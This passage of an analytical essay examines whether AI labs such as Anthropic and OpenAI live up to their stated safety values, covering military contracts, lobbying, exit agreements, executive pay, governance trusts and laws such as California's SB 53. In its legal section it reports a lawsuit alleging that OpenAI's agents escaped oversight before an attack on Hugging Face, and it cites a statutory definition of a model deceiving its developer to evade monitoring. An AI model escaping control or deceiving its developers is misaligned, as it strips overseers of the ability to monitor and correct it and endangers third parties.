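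The case against Anthropic is that a private company should not decide which lawful acts an elected government may carry out, especially if a commander might discover the restriction during an operation. This is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to say that the company acted without integrity, because Anthropic had stated its limits openly and the department knew about them when it objected. A reliable supplier does what its contract provides, and Anthropic never agreed to supply a model for every lawful use.

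Critics on the opposite side could say that the limits are narrow. Safety values restrict Anthropic's military sales only on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company decides the rest as any supplier would. It was willing to work for the military and developed a version of Claude for national security. Its surveillance rule protects only Americans. Its objection to autonomous weapons, as reported, is that current models are not reliable enough, so it could drop the objection as models improve.

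At those two points, however, the limit has cost the company money. The department's original contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, only about 1% of the $16.28 billion in revenue that the company reported for the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. But when Anthropic refused, it couldn't know that it would lose only the contract. It also risked losing contractors as customers and making an enemy of the government that regulates it. The refusal is therefore better evidence of robustness than the size of the contract suggests.

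Safety concerns have also limited sales to private customers. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities, to selected organisations doing security work. The company gave up revenue from selling the model more widely, at least for a time, though a restricted launch of a powerful model is also good publicity.

### Lobbying and political money

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken different positions on California AI bills. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that the bill could slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it.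 Before he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, in 2025, Anthropic endorsed it and OpenAI asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements.

OpenAI can defend its position as consistent. Sam Altman had asked the US Senate in May 2023 for a federal agency to license powerful models, and a company can sincerely prefer one national rule to fifty state rules. But Congress had passed no such law in 2024, so defeating the state bill left developers with no comparable duties. A company that opposes a bill because it wants a better one can show this by naming the provisions it would accept immediately, in any legislature. Even a proposal may not convince critics. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) links to an earlier column by Michael Hiltzik, which argued that the big AI companies' plan for government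 regulation amounted to self-regulation.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that suited it. Anthropic supported SB 53, but it already published much of what the bill would require, so the bill demanded fewer changes from it than from a lab with no framework. Its support may still be sincere, but it is weak evidence that safety values shape the company's lobbying.

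If integrity means that a lab's other activities must not undermine its safety work, the comparison favours Anthropic. Outside rules protect a lab's safety work from commercial pressure, so helping to pass them supports that protection and helping to defeat them removes it, whatever the lab's reasons.

Political spending also raises the question of whose money counts as the company's. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates). The PAC began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and opposed Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. Brockman gave his own money, whereas Anthropic gave $20 million of company money in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports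 candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Under the matching standard, outsiders can compare Anthropic's gift directly with what the company has declared, because the company made the gift. OpenAI did not make Brockman's gift, and its declarations don't commit its employees to vote or donate in a particular way.

Political spending by OpenAI's president differs from an ordinary employee's because his wealth comes largely from the company and legislators are likely to treat his spending as a signal of what the company wants. If OpenAI disagreed with the campaign against Bores, it could easily say so publicly. If it agreed, the private donation did what a company donation would have done, without the company having to defend it. Even if the money was personal, OpenAI's leadership may still be working against outside checks on the company.

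### What staff may say when they leave

OpenAI's leaving agreements were the clearest conflict between a declared value and an ordinary company function. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, refused to sign even though he expected to lose shares worth far more than everything else his family owned.

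Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause allowing it to do so should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI this power. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from their promise not to disparage it.

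OpenAI's threat to cancel equity could have silenced people even though the company never carried it out. If someone stayed silent for fear of losing their savings, OpenAI would have had no reason to cancel their equity, so its clean record doesn't show that the threat had no effect. This weakens the company's best defence, which is that it never acted on the threat and withdrew the terms quickly. The quick withdrawal is also less impressive because it came after the terms were made public.

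These terms fail the whole-organisation standard even in its modest sense, which requires only that a lab's other activities not undermine its safety commitments. Outsiders rely heavily on what people who have worked at a lab tell them. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power, for example, is one of the few first-hand accounts of how OpenAI treated its superalignment pledge. Punishing such statements by contract makes every other safety promise harder to check. A lawyer could have caused this problem without thinking about safety, simply by copying an aggressive template to protect the company's reputation.

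Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, wrote that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy not to impose such terms in a way that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. This was an unusual use of a policy about models, because it restricted what the company's lawyers could put in a contract. It also turned a vague value into a commitment on employment terms, where the company had failed to uphold that value.

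In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which sets out how staff can report problems internally and confirms their right to go to regulators. A published policy at least lets employees quote the rules to their managers, but it can't show whether people who use it keep their jobs. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many reports the company received, what it did about them, and how many of the people who made them still worked there a year later.

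### Pay and release dates

Wexcombe's bonuses for early release are invented, and there is no public evidence that a leading lab pays such bonuses. There is also little evidence that labs avoid them, because companies rarely publish sales commissions or internal release targets. Anthropic's preparations for its stock market listing in November 2026 made it clearer how the company pays its leaders.

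NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, including a salary of about $654,000 and more than $13 million in stock and options. Anthropic said it pays executives mostly in equity to keep them and to align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. Awards it made in 2026 were conditional on continued service and the completion of a legal step in the listing. The article mentions no condition tied to safety.

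The annual awards are small compared with what the founders already own. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, so each holding was worth about $23 billion. If a long delay to a model cut the price by 10%, each founder would lose about $2.3 billion on paper.

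The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their personal loss in this example to under $500 million. The pledge doesn't remove the incentive to launch faster, because a higher share price also increases the amount a founder can give to good causes. The same applies to the company's Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 5% of Anthropic and was worth roughly $82 billion at that closing price.

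Anthropic can answer that long-term equity is a better incentive than most alternatives. Someone whose shares vest over several years will lose money if a careless release causes a disaster in the second year, whereas a salesperson with a quarterly bonus may already have been paid. This incentive works for harms that would damage the company, but less well for harms that fall mainly on outsiders or that nobody can trace to a particular model.

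Stock also affects employees far below the founders. Gulf News reports that the listing made thousands of employees millionaires, and some of them presumably test models for dangerous capabilities. A tester who owns shares faces a milder form of the conflict that Wexcombe creates for its sales staff. A lab could reduce this conflict by having senior testers report to a committee whose members own no shares, or by paying testers more in cash. It could also publish whether a failed safety test has ever reduced an executive's pay.

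### Bodies meant to protect the mission

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic explains that this status in Delaware requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose. That purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

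Public benefit corporation status mainly gives directors freedom. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

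They could also have weighed those considerations and sold anyway. A duty to balance interests doesn't set how much weight each one gets, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it. If an attacker uses Claude to damage a hospital, the hospital can't sue Anthropic's directors for giving its interests too little weight. The status therefore does more to let directors act on the company's declared values than to make them do so.

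In the same filing, Anthropic warns that it can't assure investors it will achieve its purpose, which the Los Angeles Times treats as a reason for doubt. The warning is less damaging than it looks, because Kirby's account requires an organisation only to pursue its purpose. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports a more relevant warning from Anthropic, that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon commercial opportunities. Investors who bought shares after reading that have little ground for complaint if Anthropic does so.

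#### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people without a financial interest in the company would choose most of its board. The Trust holds a single share that carries no right to profits. Its chair receives a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In the autumn of 2026 it had one empty seat and four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

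Ortutay describes how the seven seats on Anthropic's board are divided.

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust alone |
| 3 | The other shareholders, among whom the seven founders together have 50.1% of the vote |
| 1 | The Trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment or removal |

Anthropic counts the seventh director as one of the Trust's, which gives the Trust a majority. But the company expects the founders to control the nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic can put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee because stock exchange rules exempt companies with a controlling owner from the usual independence requirement. If the Trust and the founders disagreed, the Trust could replace three directors by itself, but it would need the consent of people on the founders' side to replace a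 fourth.

The Trust also can't dismiss the chief executive or stop a release. Gadinis points out that trustees who disagree with management would have to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support him, since none of the four is known mainly for AI safety research. The board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose two members are the head of a pharmaceutical company and a former White House official.

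A defender can say that the trustees don't need to be specialists, since their job is to choose directors who will listen to specialists. The structure also protects Anthropic well from public shareholders, who can't force it to launch a model or replace its leaders. The founders keep their votes even if they give away nearly all their shares. But they are themselves large shareholders, and the Trust's fourth seat is least secure when they are tempted, which is when the Trust is supposed to matter most. The directors the Trust elects will also own stock, because Anthropic will pay its outside directors $325,000 a year in shares and $100,000 in cash.

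The founders' special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. The Trust may therefore become much more powerful in ten or twenty years, but the most dangerous decisions may come sooner.

#### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit. When it restructured in October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 26% of a new public benefit corporation and can appoint and remove that corporation's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop a release. Delaware's attorney general accepted the restructuring on the condition that the corporation's directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security.

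On paper this is stronger than Anthropic's arrangement, because the Foundation can replace a majority of the board without the founders' consent, and the rule for safety decisions ranks the mission first instead of requiring directors to balance it against profit. Its main weakness is that most of the same people sit on both boards, so a Foundation director who thinks the corporation's board has made a mistake would usually be criticising a decision they took part in. The Foundation's assets are also largely its stake in the company, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it has a financial interest in the company's success.

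#### Whether anyone has used these powers

Ortutay and KSL describe the Trust's powers in some detail but report no case of the Trust using them against Anthropic's commercial interest. This could mean that management has never given the trustees reason to act, or that the trustees are unwilling to.

OpenAI's non-profit board used its power once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors objected, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so this was not a clear test of safety against profit. It did show that a board's legal power has little effect if the staff can leave together and an investor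 is ready to hire them. The staff also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, so the company's pay arrangements helped to reverse the board's decision.

OpenAI has presented its pauses in 2026 as company decisions, and they don't show what the Foundation would do if management refused to pause. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that "the real test" will come if public benefit becomes costly. The bodies that protect the mission will be tested only if public benefit is costly and management doesn't want to pursue it.

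### Revenue as a means to safety

Labs defend many of these decisions by arguing that they need commercial success to make AI safer. Amodei used this argument to defend the Gulf investments, and again on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". The argument depends on four premises, each of which could turn out to be false.

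| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A lab must have the most capable models to make such models safer or to influence other developers | Researchers without such models produce safety work that is just as useful |
| Only commercial sales and investment can pay for those models | The lab has enough money for them and still accepts money on terms it regrets |
| The lab uses its position to reduce risk more than whoever would otherwise hold it | The lab's safety decisions look the same as its rivals' whenever safety is expensive |
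| The reduction is greater than the danger the lab adds by competing | Rivals shorten their own tests to keep up with the lab's releases |

The first premise is partly true, because some faults appear only in very capable models. But outsiders can study these faults if a lab gives them access to the models, so the premise supports having a few frontier labs more than it supports any particular company being one.

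The second premise is plausible but sets no obvious upper limit on how much money a lab needs. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion, before the listing brought in about $79 billion more. That is plenty for a large safety programme, but Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. If "enough" means enough to match the richest rival, the lab will always need more, and the premise will support accepting the next investment however large the last one was.

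The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence for the third premise. A lab that simply wanted money and influence could have used the argument from revenue to justify accepting the department's terms, saying that losing the government's goodwill would weaken its voice on safety. Anthropic refused the terms, so at least once it has treated a value as a limit on earning revenue.

The fourth is the hardest for Anthropic to defend. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI systems to build better AI systems, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The automation of AI research is also one of the dangers that frontier safety frameworks most commonly cover. Anthropic is thus earning money for safety partly by pursuing something it needs safety research to control. That could still be worthwhile if rivals would otherwise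 get there with less care. But rivals can make the same argument about Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily tell which company is leading.

An argument of this kind becomes an excuse when a lab could use it to defend either choice. Suppose a government offers Wexcombe a lucrative contract with no limits on use. If Wexcombe accepts, it can say that the money will pay for safety research. If it refuses, it can say that its reputation for caution attracts the researchers it needs. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic makes a version of the second point in its filing, describing its mission as a competitive advantage in recruiting talented staff. Both of Wexcombe's arguments may be true, but neither helps an outsider predict whether it will accept the contract.

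The lab can make the argument testable by saying in advance which profitable offers it would turn down, and by publishing what it does with the money. But if Wexcombe's revenue grew from $1 billion to $10 billion while its safety budget grew from $100 million to $300 million, it could announce that it had tripled safety spending, and a critic could answer that safety's share of revenue had fallen from 10% to 3%. The total matters more if the research helps every developer, and the share matters more if the other 97% funds work that creates new dangers the research has to keep up with. Labs don't publish enough about their budgets for outsiders to calculate either figure.

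On the day of the listing, Amodei made a testable statement. He said that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. He attached no condition about competitors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, however, no longer commits it to pausing if it lacks a significant lead, and Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own. Amodei's statement and the policy are compatible as long as Anthropic's safeguards are ready on time. If the safeguards are late and a rival is ahead, Anthropic will have to depart from one or the other.

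## What law and audits require of published commitments

American law mostly enforces a version of the matching standard. A company that makes a specific false claim about its conduct can face a fraud or consumer protection case, but failing to live up to a general value usually isn't grounds for one. California goes further and legally requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. None of these laws imposes the whole-organisation standard, although parts of the California law cover employment contracts and internal governance.

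### Statements too vague to enforce

American courts use the word "puffery" for statements so general or boastful that no reasonable person would rely on them. Puffery can't support a fraud claim, even if the company behaves badly.

The health insurer Cigna's code of ethics stressed acting lawfully and with integrity. After regulators penalised the company for serious violations, an investor, Minohor Singh, argued that such statements had misled shareholders. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), and Judge Cabranes wrote that "such generic statements do not invite reasonable reliance". The court described the code's declarations as textbook puffery, according to Simpson Thacher's *Tentative and Generic Compliance-Related Statements Are Not Actionable Securities Fraud* (2019).

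The law firm Dorsey (2019) contrasts Cigna's statements with more specific ones in an earlier case, *Meyer*. The solar manufacturer JinkoSolar had told investors about its pollution-control equipment and round-the-clock monitoring teams without disclosing a serious pollution problem. The court allowed the case to proceed because an investor could reasonably have concluded from these details that the pollution controls worked.

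A code of conduct can also be specific enough to mislead. The jewellery company Signet said in its code that it based employment decisions on merit, but investors alleged that managers made women's careers depend on sexual favours. Signet argued that the Cigna ruling protected all such codes. A New York court held that the ruling did not protect them automatically, as A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings* explains.

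Investors can also struggle to sue as a group, as the long dispute over Goldman Sachs shows. Cohen Milstein's *Fourth Time's Not the Charm, Second Circuit Decertifies Goldman* (2023) recounts that the bank had paid a $550 million fine over undisclosed conflicts of interest. Shareholders said the bank had misled them with statements such as "Integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business" (quoted in Simpson Thacher, 2023). To sue as a group, they needed a legal presumption that they had all relied on these statements by relying on the share price. They argued that the statements had kept the price from falling until the truth came out.

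In 2021 the Supreme Court said this inference is weaker when the original statement is generic and the later disclosure is specific (Gibson Dunn, *Second Circuit Decertifies Investor Class in Long-Running Class Certification Dispute*, 2023). If the price falls on news of a particular conflict of interest, investors may be reacting to the conflict itself and may never have given weight to the statement about honesty. In 2023 the appeals court applied this reasoning and ruled that the shareholders could not sue as a class.

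The doctrine is sensible, because if "we act with integrity" guaranteed the conduct of every employee, shareholders could claim fraud over almost any misconduct. But it settles only what a court will enforce. An engineer may join a lab because its managers told her at three interviews, with examples, that safety comes first. She can reasonably rely on that claim even if a shareholder could not, and the lab may owe her an explanation that no court would order.

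### Deception and the 2026 cases

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. It has long brought cases against companies that broke their own published privacy policies, and it could treat a published safety policy the same way.

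Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, and for a first violation it usually obtains an order to change the practice, not a fine. The rule against deception concerns people who might buy or use the product, so if criminals used Wexcombe's model to attack a hospital that had never dealt with the company, the hospital would depend on the FTC using its separate power over unfair practices. That power covers substantial injuries that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

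On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed a broad investigation of AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over alleged unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). When the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). About two weeks later, the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It also asked for marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The agency needs both kinds of document because it can't show deception without comparing what a company did with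 what it told people.

States have moved faster. On 14 October eight of them sued OpenAI, each in its own courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Arizona also argues that OpenAI let commercial priorities overshadow safety and so moved away from its public-interest mission (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). That argument resembles the pursuit reading of the matching standard, but in a consumer protection case Arizona still has to connect the change of priorities to a misleading claim or an unfair practice.

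California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. An assurance of constant oversight is specific enough for a court to compare with monitoring records.

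The attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His criticism covers the whole organisation, but the lawsuit makes no separate claim about culture. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which is harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Evidence about culture could still help the state show that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

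OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The first point may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more careless than other labs'. It doesn't rebut the charge of deception, because other labs' conduct doesn't affect whether OpenAI's claims about its own oversight are true. No court has yet ruled on either allegation.

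### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that earned more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier framework. The main change is the duty to comply, which makes ignoring the framework a violation even if the lab misled nobody. Before 2026, a lab that ignored its framework faced criticism and perhaps a deception claim.

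The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. The Act lets the developer set its own thresholds and safeguards, so a lab could comply with a threshold that is far too high.

A developer must also publish a report on each new model before or when it deploys the model. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If this rule had applied in March 2025, Google could not lawfully have waited three weeks to publish such a summary for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Calling the release experimental would probably not have exempted it, because the exception covers only models that a developer gives to third parties primarily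 for development or evaluation.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the definition requires actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that copied records from a foreign health system without hurting anyone might therefore not trigger the duty. Even if it did, the Act would require the developer to tell California but not the health system.

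The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer has followed its framework. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a lab that misses its own threshold through an honest mistake can still be liable.

Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Legislators reduced this maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every 16 minutes. The penalty alone would not deter a company of that size, though a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might.

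Private groups can't sue over violations of SB 53 (National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026)), but they can try other laws. Four advocacy groups are seeking an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta is also using (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

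SB 53 comes closest to the whole-organisation standard in its rules on employment, which protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop these employees from telling the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and quarterly reports to directors. A salesperson who learned that managers had cut a test short would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and these rules don't protect anyone who takes a concern to a newspaper.

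### Changing a framework under SB 53

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's permission to change the framework, even to weaken it.

Developers have 30 days after changing a framework to publish the change, so people who rely on the framework get no advance notice. Suppose Wexcombe raises its cyber threshold on 1 June, releases a model on 2 June that would have failed the old threshold, and publishes the new framework on 30 June. It would have met the deadline. The state could still argue that a developer must follow the version on its website until it posts a new one, and that leaving the old threshold there misled readers. The Act doesn't expressly settle which version applies in the interval. Legislators could remove the doubt by making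 a weaker framework take effect only some months after publication.

A company can also have both a legally required framework and a voluntary policy. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and it continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The law's duty to comply most clearly covers the framework. The law's ban on false statements is wider, and would apply if Anthropic misrepresented how it manages catastrophic risk under either document.

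### Other laws and the White House Accord

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties that apply whether or not a company has promised anything. A company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes such risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

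In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, under which the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it.

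| Law or agreement | Basis of the duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer's own framework, plus reporting rules | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | The developer's own framework, plus reporting rules | Signed, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties set by the law | Applied since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
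| White House Accord | A voluntary joint statement | Signed in September 2026 |

The Accord at least provides for an independent assessment of each company's controls, which the 2023 White House pledges lacked. But it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The FTC might still be able to use the Accord, even though it is voluntary. A lab that advertised an independent audit of its controls without ever hiring an auditor would be making a deceptive claim.

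Several American proposals focus on who checks AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits. California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in later injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. In early October 2026, CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that Governor Newsom had recently signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards, but did not name them. In November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court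 over rogue AI behaviour* reports that members of Congress are debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

### Wexcombe's promises in vague and precise words

Wexcombe could express its value and its threshold in vague or precise terms.

- **Vague value:** "Safety is at the heart of everything we do."
- **Precise value:** "We pay no bonus that depends on a model's release date."
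- **Vague threshold:** "We apply appropriate safeguards to models with advanced cyber abilities."
- **Precise threshold:** "If a model completes 10 of the 50 attacks in our test, we will not release it until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying and failing to defeat its safeguards."

Suppose Wexcombe is large enough for all these laws to apply. It releases a model that completed 14 of the attacks, does no outside testing, and keeps paying bonuses for early release.

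| Regime | Vague value | Precise value | Vague threshold | Precise threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud | No | Yes, if it misled investors | Unlikely | Yes, if Wexcombe never meant it or lied about keeping it |
| FTC deception | No | Yes, if customers cared | Unlikely | Yes, if customers cared |
| SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | No | Only if it is in the framework | Hard to prove a breach | Yes |
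| EU AI Act | No | No | No, but Wexcombe must reduce the risk anyway | Not as a promise, but it is evidence of what Wexcombe thought necessary |
| White House Accord | No | No | No | No |

The column for the precise value is the surprising one. By turning "safety comes first" into a factual claim about pay, Wexcombe lets a regulator check an influence on its testers. It could also put the rule about bonuses in its framework as an internal governance practice, and California could then penalise it for breaking that rule. The law doesn't require Wexcombe to do this, but it lets the company bind its own sales department.

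The vague threshold also carries some risk for Wexcombe. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds, and a single sentence about "appropriate safeguards" doesn't do that. The attorney general could argue that Wexcombe had failed to publish a compliant framework, without having to prove that the safeguards were inappropriate.

### Whether liability rewards vagueness

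A company's lawyer could read that table as advice to choose the vague wording. Dorsey similarly thinks the Cigna ruling "effectively offered companies guidance" on describing their compliance policies. The court had noted that Cigna surrounded its statements with remarks about the regulations' complexity, which suggested caution. So liability adds to the incentive companies already have under the matching standard to declare little. SB 53 could make the problem worse, since a lab that promises 200 hours of outside testing and delivers 150 has broken the law, whereas a lab that promised none has not.

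Labs have an incentive to keep their published commitments vague, but other pressures push them to be specific. A bank choosing between two models may want a precise assurance about security, and a lab that offers only generalities could lose the sale. Employees and insurers can also ask for details. These pressures are weakest for promises that protect third parties, where frontier frameworks matter most, and strongest for promises that protect customers.

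Legislators can answer this objection by requiring a minimum. SB 53 does so only for subject matter, so a lab has to say something about thresholds, but what it says can be undemanding. The EU's duties answer the objection better, because a provider has to reduce serious risks however vaguely it writes. However, regulators must then decide what counts as enough, often knowing less about the model than the company does. A legal minimum works best together with an enforceable framework, since the minimum applies even where a lab has promised nothing, and the framework holds the lab to the more exact commitments it knows how to make. Lawmakers could also reduce the penalty for missing, in good faith, a voluntary target stricter than the minimum, so that labs are not worse off for having set one.

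Outside audits are another way to discourage vague commitments. An auditor can report that a commitment is too vague to test, which can embarrass the developer even if the vagueness is lawful. An earlier draft of SB 53 required audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Instead of audits, the final Act requires only that developers describe how they use third parties. Without the audits, the attorney general is left to enforce a duty whose breach will usually be visible only inside the company.

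### What an auditor can find out

Incentives are easier to audit than culture because companies write many of them down. An auditor with full access could read Wexcombe's bonus plan, see who approved each release, and compare the planned length of every safety test with its actual length. If tests often overran in quiet months but always finished on time before a launch, the auditor would have good evidence of pressure, even if no manager had told anyone to hurry.

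How an auditor selects records affects what the audit finds. Suppose Wexcombe ran 200 tests in a year and improperly shortened four of them. An auditor who examined 20 tests chosen at random would miss all four about 65% of the time. If the four were among the 20 tests that finished closest to a launch, an auditor who examined those 20 would find all four. An audit of incentives should therefore start where the temptation was greatest, and its report should explain how the auditor chose the sample.

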